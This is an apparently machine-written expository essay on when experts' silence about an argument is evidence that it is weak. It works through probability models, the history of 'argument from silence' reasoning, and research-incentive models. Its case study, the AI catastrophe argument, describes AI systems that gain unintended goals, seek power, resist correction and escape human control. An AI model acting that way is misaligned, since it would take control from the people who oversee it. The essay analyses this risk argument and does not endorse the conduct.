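# Inferring the weakness of an argument from experts' failure to take it up

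## What the inference says and what silence can mean

Someone who has not heard that the Eiffel Tower has collapsed can safely conclude that it still stands. In *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, Sanford Goldberg (2022) gives this as an example of a very common kind of reasoning, "if it had happened, I would have heard." A sports fan who fears that the team is about to trade its star player reasons the same way when the evening passes without news. Reporters would notice a trade and publish it, and the fan would see the report. The reasoning goes wrong when reporters do not follow the subject. Goldberg once told a friend that extreme world poverty had fallen a great deal in two decades, and the friend denied it because he thought he would have heard. The fall was real, but it had received little news coverage.

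People apply the same reasoning to arguments. When they notice that specialists never discuss an argument with a startling conclusion, they decide that the argument must be weak. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, has described reasoning in roughly this way about the risks of AI. Whether he and others were right depends on what experts' silence is evidence of.

Uptake is an expert's public endorsement, use or development of an argument. Silence means that an expert has neither endorsed nor answered the argument publicly, so a specialist who publishes a refutation is not silent. A strong argument gives its conclusion substantial support, while a weak one gives it little, though the conclusion may still be true.

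### The inference in premises

Written out in full, the inference has more steps than people usually notice when they make it:

1. If the argument were strong, the relevant experts would by now have met it and evaluated it.
2. If they had evaluated it, many of them would have recognised its strength.
3. If they had recognised its strength, some of them would have endorsed, used or developed it in public.
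4. If they had done that, an attentive outsider would have heard.
5. An attentive outsider has heard of no uptake.
6. So the argument is probably weak.

If any one of the first four premises fails, an outsider will hear nothing about an argument even if it is strong. The conclusion includes the word "probably" because nobody believes that any of the four always holds.

The closest published version of this inference concerns objections to what experts already believe. Hrishikesh Joshi holds that laypeople may trust experts only if the experts publicly answer even poor objections. In *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, Neil Levy (2026) replies that a layperson may ignore an unanswered objection because experts would have dealt with it by now if it were any good. He builds on coverage, Goldberg's term for a community's reliability in finding and passing on truths of a given kind. To ignore the objection,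 the layperson must be justified in believing that experts would have addressed it if it deserved an answer, that they would have changed their minds if it were good enough, and that the public would have heard about the change.

Levy accepts that the last of these often fails. He imagines a video claiming that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 2.45 to 3.98 degrees, rather than the 2.5 to 4 degrees that climate scientists estimate. A viewer cannot dismiss the claim because the news hasn't covered it, since no newspaper would report so small a revision. The same goes for a claim about the date of a Bronze Age volcanic eruption. Levy thinks the reasoning is safe for the broad outlines of beliefs central to public policy.

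Levy argues that anyone who is justified in thinking the experts reliable is already justified in thinking that the other two conditions hold, namely that the experts address worthwhile objections and change their minds when they should. This is plausible for an objection to a settled result in climate science, where the experts have a record on the question at issue. It is much less plausible for a new argument at the edge of a field, or across several fields, because an outsider does not know how reliable the experts are on that question. Levy also concedes that a person who dismisses bad objections to good science and a person who dismisses good objections to bad science may be unable to tell, from the inside, which they are.

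### Mill, Holmes and the banknote

The first three premises get much of their appeal from the picture of a marketplace of ideas, in which good ideas drive out bad ones as long as people can compete freely. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Marketplace of Ideas* traces this picture to John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) and a 1919 judicial opinion by Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., but neither man claimed as much as the inference requires.

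Mill, arguing against the suppression of opinions, held that people may presume an opinion true, for the purpose of acting on it, when everyone has had the opportunity to contest it and nobody has refuted it. This presumption supports established beliefs that have been open to attack, so it does not count against a new argument that nobody has examined. Facts and arguments, he wrote, "must be brought before" the mind to have any effect on it, and if nobody takes up the invitation to disprove a belief, "we are far enough from certainty still". He also did not expect truth to win quickly. He called the claim that truth always triumphs over persecution a "pleasant" falsehood, and said that the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther and was put down each time. The one real advantage he allowed a true opinion is that people will keep rediscovering it over the ages, until one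 rediscovery comes at a favourable time. On that timescale, a few decades of silence are little evidence that an argument is weak.

Holmes dissented in *Abrams v. United States* (1919), in which the Supreme Court upheld convictions over two leaflets. He wrote that the best test of a thought's truth is whether it can win acceptance "in the competition of the market". He was discussing whether the government may punish speech, and he called the theory an experiment. He did not say that true ideas usually win. John Milton had come closer to saying so in 1644, when he asked who ever knew truth to lose in a free and open encounter, but Frederick Schauer, in *Facts and the First Amendment*, finds little evidence that Milton was right. Thomas Joo, in *The Worst Test of Truth*, argues that the market comparison misdescribes how economic markets work. Even if Holmes's test is sound, it requires people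 to consider the thought, so an argument that no specialist has looked at has not yet been tested.

The economists' joke about the banknote is the closest parallel to the inference. Barry Popik, in *If it were a real $20 bill, someone would have picked it*, found it in a 1984 volume of *The Economist*. A student points to a five-pound note on the ground, and the professor answers that it cannot be there because somebody would have picked it up by now. In a 1993 finance textbook, the economist accepts that something is on the pavement but says it must be counterfeit. This second version fits better because the inference questions whether the neglected argument is worth anything, not whether it exists.

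The joke makes fun of the efficient market hypothesis, the thesis that prices already reflect all public information. But the economist John Kay thinks the professor is right about pavements, where people seldom drop notes, others soon pick them up, and what looks like a note is probably litter. Econlib, an economics site, also carries a charitable reading of the joke, as a call for humility in people who believe they have seen something valuable that everyone else has missed. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Gross, Me, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2010) describes how Gross found a real £10 note that Nobel laureates and chief executives had left on the floor at Davos. The blogger's own find, near Wall Street, was an advertisement folded to look like money.

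Whether the professor's reasoning is sensible or silly in a given case depends on the argument's exposure, meaning how many people have examined it closely enough to tell whether it is sound. Slate Star Codex's *Money On The Ground* (2014) points out that a person may easily be the first to see a banknote that someone has just dropped, but that a note which has supposedly lain in Times Square for a week should make anyone suspicious. An argument that thousands of specialists have known for thirty years is less like the note in Times Square than it seems, because passers-by recognise money at a glance, can pick it up in a second, and keep it, whereas an argument can take months to evaluate and the expert who does the work may get nothing for it. The size of a profession and the age of an argument are therefore poor measures of exposure, which an outsider can rarely observe.

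### Five states behind one silence

When an expert has never mentioned an argument in public, an outsider can't tell from that silence which of five positions the expert is in. One expert may never have come across the argument. Another may have come across it but set it aside without evaluating it. A third may have evaluated it and thought it was bad, and a fourth may have thought it was good, without either telling anyone. A fifth may have thought about it and have no opinion.

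The inference relies on quiet rejection. If most of the silent experts read the argument carefully and rejected it, their silence is good evidence that it is weak, perhaps nearly as good as published refutations. It is slightly worse because others can check a published refutation, whereas an expert who keeps her reasons to herself may have rejected a garbled version of the argument, and nobody will correct her.

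When experts quietly accept an argument, their acceptance is evidence that it is strong, not weak. Mill thought quiet acceptance was common in the England of his day, where few people suffered legal penalties for their opinions but social stigma led many to disguise them or do nothing to spread them. Hrishikesh Joshi argues in *The Epistemic Significance of Social Pressure* that where people have social incentives not to share evidence against a belief, the evidence in circulation is likely to be lopsided. Such pressure can silence those who believe an argument when their field laughs at it, or those who doubt it once the field has come to admire it.

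If an expert never came across the argument, her silence is evidence of its weakness only to the extent that strong arguments reach experts more often than weak ones do. If she put it aside because a quick look suggested a familiar kind of mistake, her reaction is some evidence against it, since experience makes people decent judges at a glance. Her reaction is no evidence if she put it aside because the subject was outside her field or she was busy with other work. If she thought hard about the argument and still had no opinion, that counts against it when its advocates present it as decisive. It counts much less when they claim only to have shown that a danger deserves attention, because an expert can find such an argument reasonable and still not know what to conclude.

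The silence of ten experts who read an argument and rejected it may be stronger evidence that it is weak than the silence of a thousand who never came across it, because only the ten have judged it.

In conversation, by contrast, people often read silence as assent. *Conversational silence, reconsidered* (Anna Klieber, 2024) sets out Goldberg's view that speakers in a cooperative conversation are entitled by default to expect that a listener who stays silent after an assertion has not rejected it. Goldberg allows that repression, politeness or the triviality of the subject can cancel this entitlement. Jennifer Lackey, in *Silence and Objecting*, objects that people stay silent for too many reasons, from low status to tiredness, and that others usually cannot tell which reason applies. An expert who has published nothing on an argument is usually not in a conversation about it, so Goldberg's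 entitlement does not cover her silence. Lackey's point still applies, because her reasons for not publishing are usually hidden too.

### The catastrophe argument

AI researchers, meaning people who publish on or build AI systems whether or not they have studied the risks, were for years mostly silent about an argument that many of them now discuss. This argument, the catastrophe argument, holds that AI systems far more capable than people may pursue goals their makers did not intend, with catastrophic results for humanity. Its advocates reason as follows. Developers are trying to build systems that outperform people at most intellectual work, and they may succeed. They train a system by reinforcing behaviour that looks right, rather than programming its goals directly, and quite different goals can produce the same good behaviour during training. The finished system may therefore have a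 goal that nobody intended, and this may show only in circumstances that training did not cover. Nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and less interference, so a system that plans well may acquire power and resist correction. If it is far more capable than the people who try to stop it, they may lose control of it permanently. Some critics doubt that such systems will have stable goals, or that they will become capable enough to escape human control. Others expect developers to find and fix the problem in weaker systems first. Most advocates think catastrophe is too probable to ignore, but do not claim that it is certain.

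### Credence, odds and the likelihood ratio

Credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. Odds express that probability as a ratio, so a credence of 75% is odds of 3 to 1 in favour. Odds are convenient because updating them on new evidence takes only multiplication.

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of experts' silence about an argument is the probability of that silence if the argument is weak, divided by its probability if the argument is strong. A ratio of 1 means the silence is no evidence either way.

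Suppose a reader thinks an argument is equally likely to be weak or strong, so the odds are 1 to 1. She estimates that experts would be silent about a weak argument with probability 90%, and about a strong one with probability 30%. Silence is therefore three times as likely if the argument is weak. The odds that it is weak become 3 to 1, and her credence that it is strong falls from 50% to 25%. Then she learns that experts in this field hardly ever publish on questions of this kind. Although she has learned nothing new about the argument itself, she raises her estimate of the probability of silence about a strong argument from 30% to 80%. The ratio of the two probabilities shrinks from 3 to 1.125, so her credence that the argument is strong should have fallen only to about 47%.

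Her credence in the conclusion is separate from her credence that the argument is strong, because a weak argument can have a true conclusion. Suppose she would give the conclusion 60% if the argument were strong and 5% if it were weak. When her credence that the argument is strong falls from 50% to 25%, her credence in the conclusion falls from about 33% to about 19%.

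## When silence is evidence: the probabilities

Experts' silence about an argument is evidence that it is weak only if they would probably have spoken up for a strong one. Philosophers and historians have studied when the lack of any report of an event, such as a battle or a player's trade, is a reason to think it never happened. Much of their work also applies to arguments, although experts can stay silent about an argument for reasons that don't apply to events.

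### Goldberg's five conditions

In *Relying on Others* (2010), Goldberg asks when "I would have heard about it by now" is good enough reasoning to give a person knowledge. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, list his five conditions:

- Source existence: some people in her community make it their business to report on matters of this kind.
- Reliable coverage: those people would find out about the matter and report it accurately.
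- Sufficient interval: they have had enough time to do so.
- Silence: they have reported nothing.
- Receptivity: she would have come across a report if they had made one.

Goldberg's sports fan meets all five, but with an argument any of them can fail.

Some arguments have experts whose job is to assess them. A journal that receives a new proof about prime numbers, for example, will ask a number theorist to check it. But no profession has the job of assessing an argument that combines claims about machine learning, economics and the philosophy of mind. AI researchers come closest to filling that role for the catastrophe argument, but someone who works on image recognition has no duty to assess it and no obvious place to publish her verdict.

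Reliable coverage is harder to achieve too. A reporter can confirm a trade with two phone calls, whereas an expert can misjudge an argument, and colleagues with the same training may misjudge it in the same way. Coverage need not be perfect. Pedersen and Kallestrup mention that *Der Spiegel* published an obituary of the elder George Bush in 2012, while he was still alive, and they ask only that a source be right about a high proportion of claims. But a source that is right about a high proportion of claims overall may be right about only a low proportion on the question at hand. Gerken (2012), in *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others*, distinguishes between ways of forming beliefs that are reliable in general, in the local circumstances, and for the particular belief. He is writing about testimony, but the distinction applies here. A field may have an excellent record on the problems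 it trains people to solve and a poor one on an argument at its edge, and an outsider usually knows only about the excellent record.

The interval begins when experts learn of the argument, which may be long after publication. How long they then need to assess it depends on the argument. A referee may need only an afternoon to find the mistake in a short proof, but nobody can quickly test a premise about machines that don't exist yet.

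A fan can check the silence condition for a trade by searching the news, but it is harder to check for an argument. An expert may endorse the argument in a lecture or use it in a paper under another name, and both count as uptake. An outsider who thinks experts have been silent may therefore have missed a small literature.

Receptivity depends on how far an endorsement travels. Pedersen and Kallestrup use Axel Gelfert's term "epistemic penetration" for the spread of information beyond the people who first obtained it, as when a national newspaper picks up a story from a global agency that got it from a reporter in the field. Endorsements of arguments spread similarly, from the specialist's paper to a review article and then to a journalist, but most go no further than the paper. Levy's example of the Bronze Age eruption illustrates this. Coverage depends on whether the experts have considered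 an objection. Levy also points out that it can survive some censorship, because an objection that a platform keeps from the public may still reach the experts.

The philosopher Douglas Walton studied when people may close a discussion because they have searched enough. *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure* (Hundleby, 2021) treats Goldberg's coverage as an extreme case, in which people dismiss a surprising claim with almost no discussion. This does little harm when the claim is that a tower has fallen, but more when people dismiss an argument, because an expert who has never heard its advocates reply to her first objection hasn't finished evaluating it.

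The five conditions together are enough for knowledge, but most people want less than that from experts' silence. They want to know whether it should change their confidence in the argument, and by how much, when the conditions only partly hold.

### Three questions from historians

Historians argue from silence when they conclude that something didn't happen because no surviving text mentions it. Milstead (2018), in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, describes two attempts to say when they may do so. John Lange (1966) asked whether such an argument could be a valid deduction, and concluded that historians needed probabilities instead. He doubted that anyone could measure these, since an event may be the only one of its kind, and expected historians to go on relying on hunches. Timothy McGrew (2014) identified three probabilities to consider: that a given author would have noticed the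 event if it happened, that he would have recorded it if he noticed it, and that the record would have survived and historians would know of it if he made one. Their product is roughly the probability that historians would have a record if the event had happened.

P(record | event) ≈ P(noticed) × P(recorded, if noticed) × P(survived, if recorded)

Suppose a historian initially thinks the event is as likely to have happened as not. If all three answers are 0.9, their product is 0.73, and the silence raises the probability that the event didn't happen from 50% to 79%. If all three are 0.67, the product is 0.30 and the probability rises only to 59%, so the silence provides very little evidence even though each step is more likely than not.

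Milstead applies this to Walter Cassels, a Victorian critic of Christianity, who argued that Papias, a second-century bishop, did not know the Gospels of Luke and John. Papias's work is lost, so Cassels relied on Eusebius, a later church historian, who does not mention Papias referring to either Gospel. The argument depends on six probabilities, three for Papias and three for Eusebius. If each is 0.6, Eusebius's silence barely changes the probability that Papias knew the Gospels. An outsider who has never heard of an expert endorsing an argument is often in Cassels's position, because he hasn't read the experts and relies on journalists and popular authors to report the experts' views.

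McGrew's questions fit arguments fairly well. To notice that an argument is strong, an expert has to come across it, evaluate it and recognise its strength. To record this, she has to say so publicly, and for the record to survive, her statement has to reach the outsider. If an event never happened, historians can be nearly certain of finding no record of it, so Milstead sets the probability of silence about a non-event close to 1. The important difference is that silence about a weak argument is less certain, because weak arguments win supporters too, some of them experts. This has little effect on what can be inferred from one expert's silence, but a large effect when a hundred experts are silent.

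All these accounts agree that silence is strong evidence only where a report was highly likely. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, credits the philosopher Elliott Sober with explaining this in terms of probabilities. Sober found that failing to find evidence always counts against a hypothesis if the evidence was more likely to turn up if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. But when the evidence was unlikely to turn up even if the hypothesis is true, the effect is so small that people can harmlessly ignore it.

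Archaeologists are often in the favourable position. Wallach (2019), in *Inference from absence*, describes the excavation of Et-Tell, which scholars took to be the biblical city of Ai. In the early 1930s the archaeologist Marquet-Krause reported that she had found remains from before and after the Middle and Late Bronze Ages but none from those periods. This convinced many scholars that the conquest of Ai in the Book of Joshua had not happened, and a larger excavation thirty years later confirmed her result. The absence was good evidence because settlements leave large amounts of pottery, and pottery lasts. Absence from the fossil record is weaker evidence. Palaeontologists thought that the coelacanth, a fish, had died out some 66 million years ago because it disappeared from the fossil record, until a fisherman caught a live one in 1938.

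Agreement with an argument rarely leaves a written trace. Experts agree with thousands of arguments that they never mention in print.

An outsider can sometimes check whether a trace was likely. Brewer describes how the geologist Robert Stern defends his view that plate tectonics paused for a long time in the Earth's past. Certain rocks form only where plates collide, and Stern finds none from that period. Critics reply that erosion may have destroyed them. Stern answers that geologists have found good evidence of plate tectonics from both before and after the gap, so rocks from the gap would probably have survived too. The same test works for a field of research. Its members' silence about an outsider's argument is stronger evidence against it if they quickly took up comparable arguments from outsiders both before and after it, and weaker evidence if they ignored several that later turned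 out to be good.

Brewer thinks scientists are right to treat missing evidence as significant even when it was never likely to appear, because this leads them to investigate why it is missing. That is a good reason to ask silent experts what they think, but not to conclude before asking them that they think the argument is bad.

### No reason for a claim, and none against it

The philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson wrote in *What I Do Not Believe, and Other Essays*, published posthumously in 1971, that he had seen no good argument for the existence of God, and that this was itself a good argument against it. Eva and Hartmann (2017) prove in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against* that reasoning of this form can be sound. They adapt a proof about scientific theories from *The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014).

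Dawid and his co-authors wanted to know why physicists trust some theories that they can't yet test. From the 1980s, for example, particle physicists were confident that the Large Hadron Collider would find some version of the Higgs mechanism, which gives particles their mass, because long efforts had turned up no other explanation of the data. The failure to find alternatives doesn't follow from the theory, so it can't confirm the theory in the usual way, but it is evidence about how many alternatives exist. If there are few, scientists are more likely to find none, and their theory is more likely to be right. Their failure therefore raises the probability that few alternatives exist, and with it the probability that the theory's predictions will hold.

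Eva and Hartmann replace alternatives to a theory with good arguments for a claim. Let H be the claim, and let F be the fact that a person has not found a good argument for it. Let Y be the number of good arguments for H that exist, whether or not anyone has found them. They impose four conditions:

1. The person is not certain how many good arguments exist.
2. The more good arguments exist, the more probable H is, or at least it is no less probable.
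3. The more good arguments exist, the less likely she is to have found none, or at least she is no more likely to.
4. Once the number of good arguments is given, her failure to find one makes no further difference to the probability of H.

The theorem is that F then lowers the probability of H if she considers at least two numbers of arguments possible such that H is more probable, and finding nothing less probable, with the larger number than with the smaller.

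The proof is short. Write y(i) for the probability that exactly i good arguments exist, h(i) for the probability of H if they do, and f(i) for the probability of finding none if they do. With the fourth condition, probability theory gives

P(H and F) − P(H) × P(F) = the sum, over all pairs i < j, of y(i) × y(j) × [h(i) − h(j)] × [f(i) − f(j)]

In each term, the first bracket is negative or zero because H becomes more probable as the number of arguments grows. The second is positive or zero because finding none becomes less probable. So no term is positive, and the pair that the theorem requires makes at least one negative. H and F therefore occur together less often than if they were unrelated, which makes F evidence against H.

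Suppose a claim is equally likely to have one good argument for it or none. The claim has a 70% chance of being true if there is such an argument and a 20% chance if there is none, so its probability before any search is 45%. A careful search would find the argument 60% of the time if it existed. After a search that finds nothing, the probability of the claim falls to 34%.

If nobody had searched, the probability would have stayed at 45%, because the chance of finding nothing would have been 100% whether or not a good argument existed. The theorem would not have applied. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, similarly argues that if nobody has looked for a drug's side effects, the lack of reports is no evidence that it has none.

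Eva and Hartmann warn that the theorem works equally well for the opposite claim. A person who has found no good argument that God exists may also have found no good argument that God doesn't, and this second failure raises the probability that God exists. They say that counting only the first failure leaves out relevant evidence. Hanson would have replied that claims of existence are special. On his view, nobody needs a separate argument against green goblins, because the lack of any good reason to believe in them is the case against them. Eva and Hartmann accept that the theorem can be used one-sidedly if he is right, but they call his view controversial in the case of God. His view is no more obviously right for the catastrophe argument. One can argue against an AI catastrophe directly, for instance by showing that capable systems will have no stable goals or that developers will correct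 them in time, so a failure to find good arguments of this kind also counts as evidence.

Scientists may fail to find an alternative to a theory because there is none or because the problem is too hard for them. Their failure makes both explanations more probable, but Dawid and colleagues show in the earlier paper that it can support the second more than the first. Similarly, experts may say nothing about an argument because they found it bad or because they found it too hard to settle.

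### One silent expert

The model that follows does not come from the literature. Its numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

For an expert to endorse an argument, she must have met it (probability h), she must evaluate it instead of putting it aside (t), it must persuade her, and she must say so in public (v). Suppose that a strong argument persuades 80% of the experts who evaluate it and a weak one persuades 10%, because experts sometimes miss the point of a good argument and sometimes fall for a bad one. Suppose also, for now, that experts whom it doesn't persuade say nothing, and that the outsider hears of every endorsement. Then

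P(silence | strong) = 1 − 0.8 × h × t × v

P(silence | weak) = 1 − 0.1 × h × t × v

and the likelihood ratio of silence is the second probability divided by the first.

In an attentive field, h might be 0.9, t 0.8 and v 0.9. Of 1,000 experts in such a field, 900 would meet the argument and 720 would evaluate it. If it were strong, it would persuade 576 of them, and about 518 would say so, leaving 482 silent. If it were weak, it would persuade 72, and about 65 would say so, leaving 935 silent. One expert's silence is therefore 1.94 times as probable if the argument is weak as if it is strong. A reader who was 50% confident that the argument is strong should lower that to 34%.

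In an inattentive field, h might be 0.4, t 0.1 and v 0.5. Then 400 of the 1,000 would come across the argument and 40 would evaluate it. A strong argument would gain 16 public endorsements and leave 984 silent, while a weak one would gain 2 and leave 998 silent. The ratio of 998 to 984 is 1.01, so the reader's credence that the argument is strong should fall from 50% to 49.6%. Published models of scientific incentives give reasons why h, t and v may be this low.

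Only the product of h, t and v matters, so one low number is enough to make silence very weak evidence. If 90% of experts meet the argument and 80% of those evaluate it, but only 10% of those it persuades say so in public, the ratio is 1.05. The ratio can be at most 4.5, when an expert is certain to meet the argument, evaluate it and say what she thinks. Her silence would then lower a credence of 50% to 18%.

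A reader usually won't know whether a field is attentive or inattentive. If she thinks the two equally likely, she should average the probabilities of silence across them before taking the ratio. The averages are 97% for a weak argument and 73% for a strong one, a ratio of 1.32, so her credence that the argument is strong falls to 43%.

### The silence of critics

Experts who find an argument unpersuasive sometimes say so. Suppose that they publish rebuttals as readily as other experts publish endorsements, so that v is the probability that an expert who has evaluated the argument says what she thinks, whether she agrees with it or not. She is then silent only if she never met the argument, never evaluated it or chose not to speak, and none of these depends on whether the argument is strong.

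P(silence | strong) = P(silence | weak) = 1 − h × t × v

The ratio is exactly 1, even in the attentive field. Silence there has a probability of 35% whether the argument is strong or weak.

The outsider has heard neither an endorsement nor a rebuttal. The missing endorsement alone gives a ratio of 1.94 in favour of weakness. But a weak argument would have been more likely to provoke a rebuttal, so the absence of one multiplies that ratio by 0.51, and the two cancel out to about 1. Someone who considers only the missing endorsement is using the evidence one-sidedly, which Eva and Hartmann warn against.

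One may object that experts don't bother to rebut bad arguments. Levy holds a similar view, that experts answer the objections worth answering and may ignore the rest. Suppose critics publish their objections to a strong argument 90% of the time and to a weak one only 10% of the time. In the attentive field the ratio becomes 2.47 and credence falls to 29%, so silence is stronger evidence of weakness than it was when critics never published. This is the best case for the inference, and it requires experts to look at nearly every argument and respond to nearly every good one.

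Critics may also be more eager to speak than supporters. If experts who reject the argument say so 90% of the time, and those who accept it say so only 50% of the time, the ratio is 0.65. Silence is then evidence that the argument is strong, and a 50% credence that it is strong rises to 60%.

People seem to reason this way about sources with a motive. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, asked 325 British participants to read eight dialogues about a politician who ignored a question on whether his government's tax reforms had worked. Participants took his silence as a sign that a claim was false if he would have liked to confirm it, and true if he would have liked to deny it. The effect was larger for a finance minister than for a junior member of parliament who might not have known the answer, and larger in parliament, where lying was illegal, than in the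 street. The researchers also asked 49 other people how biased, expert and constrained such a politician would be, and put their answers into a probabilistic model. The model predicted the participants' average judgements almost perfectly, but there were only eight averages to predict.

AI researchers have a motive to deny that their work could end in catastrophe, so if they had read the argument closely and still published no objection, their silence would support it. But most of them, unlike the politician, were never asked about the argument. Those who never evaluated it are like the junior member of parliament, and their silence is little evidence for or against it.

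### Many silent experts

People who treat silence as evidence usually mean the silence of a whole field. If each expert's silence were independent of the others', their ratios would multiply. In the attentive field, with critics again saying nothing, five silent experts would give a ratio of 28, and twenty would give a ratio of about 580,000. Someone who says that thousands of specialists can't all have missed a good argument is doing this calculation informally.

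The calculation is wrong if the experts share a reason for staying silent. In Stephens's example, a lack of bear tracks in the snow around his cabin is normally evidence that no bear has been there. But if a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks is staying with him, there will be no tracks whether or not a bear came. Checking more of the snow doesn't help, because the friend would have covered up any tracks there too.

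A shared filter is a common cause, such as a field's boundaries or reputational risk, that keeps nearly all its members from evaluating an argument or speaking about it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that such a filter is at work, whether the argument is strong or weak, and that it silences everyone. Otherwise each expert behaves independently as in the attentive field. The ratio for n silent experts is then

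(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9352ⁿ) ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4816ⁿ)

where 0.9352 and 0.4816 are the probabilities that one expert is silent about a weak and a strong argument. For a reader who starts with an even credence, the results are as follows.

| Silent experts | Ratio if independent | Ratio with possible filter | Credence that the argument is strong | Probability that the filter is at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
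| 1 | 1.94 | 1.50 | 40% | 38% |
| 5 | 28 | 2.52 | 28% | 54% |
| 20 | about 580,000 | 1.61 | 38% | 77% |
| 100 | more than 10²⁸ | 1.00 | 49.9% | 99.9% |

The ratio cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.3, or 3.33, because silence about a strong argument always has a probability of at least 30%. It peaks below that limit, at five experts, and then falls until the silence of a hundred experts is no evidence.

The fall occurs because weak arguments persuade some people, so total silence in a large field is unlikely even when an argument is weak. If a hundred attentive experts had each been free to evaluate a weak argument and speak about it, six or seven would probably have endorsed it. The chance that none would have done so is about one in 800. Total silence is therefore almost as hard to explain by the argument's weakness as by its strength. The filter explains it easily, and the better conclusion is that nobody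 was looking or nobody felt able to speak. If only a few experts are silent, they may have read the argument and rejected it, but a large field that produces no supporters at all more likely never considered it.

This result depends on disputable assumptions, but the 30% chance of a filter is not crucial. If the chance is only 5%, the ratio climbs to nearly 12 at seven silent experts but falls back to 1.02 at a hundred.

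The number of experts a weak argument would persuade matters more. Some arguments are so bad that they would persuade only one expert in a thousand instead of one in ten. A hundred attentive experts could easily all stay silent about such an argument, so the ratio for their silence is 3.19, close to the maximum. Total silence is therefore evidence against an argument if the only alternative to its being strong is that it is absurd. It is much weaker evidence if the alternative is that the argument is plausible but flawed, since arguments of that kind usually find some defenders.

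The filter may also be more likely for weak arguments than for strong ones, because experts draw their field's boundaries partly from experience of what has wasted their time. If the chance of a filter is 30% for a weak argument and 20% for a strong one, the ratio for a large silent field settles at 1.5 instead of 1. The evidence then comes from experts having shut the argument out of their field, and counting more silent members adds nothing.

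Finally, real filters let some endorsements through. Suppose 2% of experts would publicly endorse a strong argument despite the filter, and 0.25% a weak one. Among a hundred experts, a strong argument would then have about two supporters, so if it has none, the ratio is 5.9 and the silence is substantial evidence. But if exactly one of the hundred has endorsed it, the ratio is 0.79, and an even credence rises to 56%. A few open supporters can therefore outweigh the silence of everyone else. Wallach reports that archaeologists often disregard one or two stray finds, such as a single camel bone in an early layer, because later activity could have put them there. An outsider who disregards the few experts who endorse an argument needs a similar explanation of how they came to be mistaken.

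### From the argument to its conclusion

Most people care less about whether the catastrophe argument is strong than about whether a catastrophe will happen. Suppose a reader would give catastrophe a probability of 30% if the argument were strong and 5% if it were weak, because there could be other reasons to expect one. If s is her credence that the argument is strong, then

P(catastrophe) = 0.30 × s + 0.05 × (1 − s)

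At a credence of 50% in the argument, her probability of catastrophe is 17.5%. With five silent experts and a possible filter, her credence drops to 28%, the largest fall in the table, and the probability of catastrophe drops to 12%. Her credence falls by 22 percentage points but the probability of catastrophe by only 5.5, because catastrophe is just 25 points more likely if the argument is strong than if it is weak. The silence of one expert in the inattentive field would lower the probability of catastrophe from 17.5% to 17.4%. Even if silence proved that the argument was weak, that probability would still be 5%.

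This result depends heavily on the 5% probability that the reader gives catastrophe without the argument. If the argument were the only reason to take catastrophe seriously, that probability might be 0.1%. The same fall in credence would then lower the probability of catastrophe nearly in proportion, from 15% to 8.5%.

The calculation also assumes, much like Eva and Hartmann's fourth condition, that silence affects the probability of catastrophe only through the strength of this one argument. That could be wrong, because experts who expected a catastrophe for some other reason might have warned about it without mentioning the argument. The lack of such warnings is further evidence against catastrophe if those experts were free to speak, but very little evidence if the same filter would have silenced them too.

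## Why researchers may leave a strong argument alone: models of incentives

Experts will speak up for a strong argument only if some of them first evaluate it. Whether they do depends partly on what they gain by it, such as career advancement. Philosophers and economists have modelled how competent, self-interested researchers choose their work. In some of these models, ambition leads a community to pursue nearly every promising idea, while in others good ideas are neglected even though nobody has made a mistake in reasoning.

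### Prizes and the division of labour

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists in 1787 choosing between Lavoisier's new chemistry and the older theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston. An experiment then shifts the evidence from 51% in favour of phlogiston to 51% against. If every chemist followed the evidence, the whole profession would soon change sides. Kitcher thinks this would be a badly run community, because some chemists should work on each theory when the evidence is so evenly balanced.

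In his main model, many chemists want to know the structure of a molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or build models by guesswork, and they agree that crystallography is more likely to work. High-minded chemists therefore all choose crystallography, and they never find the structure if only model-building can reveal it.

Kitcher then supposes that whoever finds the structure will win a prize. If a method works, everyone using it is equally likely to be the winner. A chemist's chance of winning is therefore the chance that her method succeeds, divided by the number of people using it. She can have a better chance with the less promising method if fewer people are using it.

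In one version, the chance that a method succeeds with n workers is

p(n) = p × (1 − e^(−kn))

where p is its chance of success with unlimited workers and k measures how quickly extra effort pays off. Take 100 chemists and some invented values: p is 0.6 for crystallography and 0.3 for model-building, k is 0.2 for both, and at most one of the methods can work. If everyone uses crystallography, the community has a 60% chance of finding the structure and each chemist has a 0.6% chance of the prize. One chemist who switched to model-building would have a 5.4% chance, nine times as high. Others follow her until about 67 use crystallography and 33 build models, when nobody gains by switching. The community's chance of success is now almost 90%, although no chemist was trying to raise it.

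Kitcher gets a similar result for theories when scientists want to be remembered as early champions of the one that wins. If two rival theories have probabilities of 55% and 45%, about 45 scientists in 100 may end up working on the less probable one. The inference from silence relies on a motive of this kind, because an expert who noticed a strong argument that her colleagues had missed could make her name by championing it.

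Michael Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, extends this defence of ambition. The priority rule gives the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, even if rivals were close behind. Strevens explains the rule as a way of allocating effort among research programmes to benefit society. Remco Heesen (2019), in *The credit incentive to be a maverick*, sets out the underlying model. In the model, scientists choose among independent problems, and each additional worker on a problem raises the chance of solving it by less than the one before. If scientists receive credit in proportion to the expected impact of their contributions, those who seek credit will distribute themselves in a way that maximises total expected impact. In such a community, an important argument that nobody was working on would offer more credit than a crowded topic, so somebody would take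 it up.

### Who gets the prize for evaluating an argument?

Kitcher's result depends on how quickly effort pays off. Some methods need a critical mass of workers, and the first few achieve almost nothing. His formula for this case is

p(n) = p × (3n² − 2n³/m) ÷ m²

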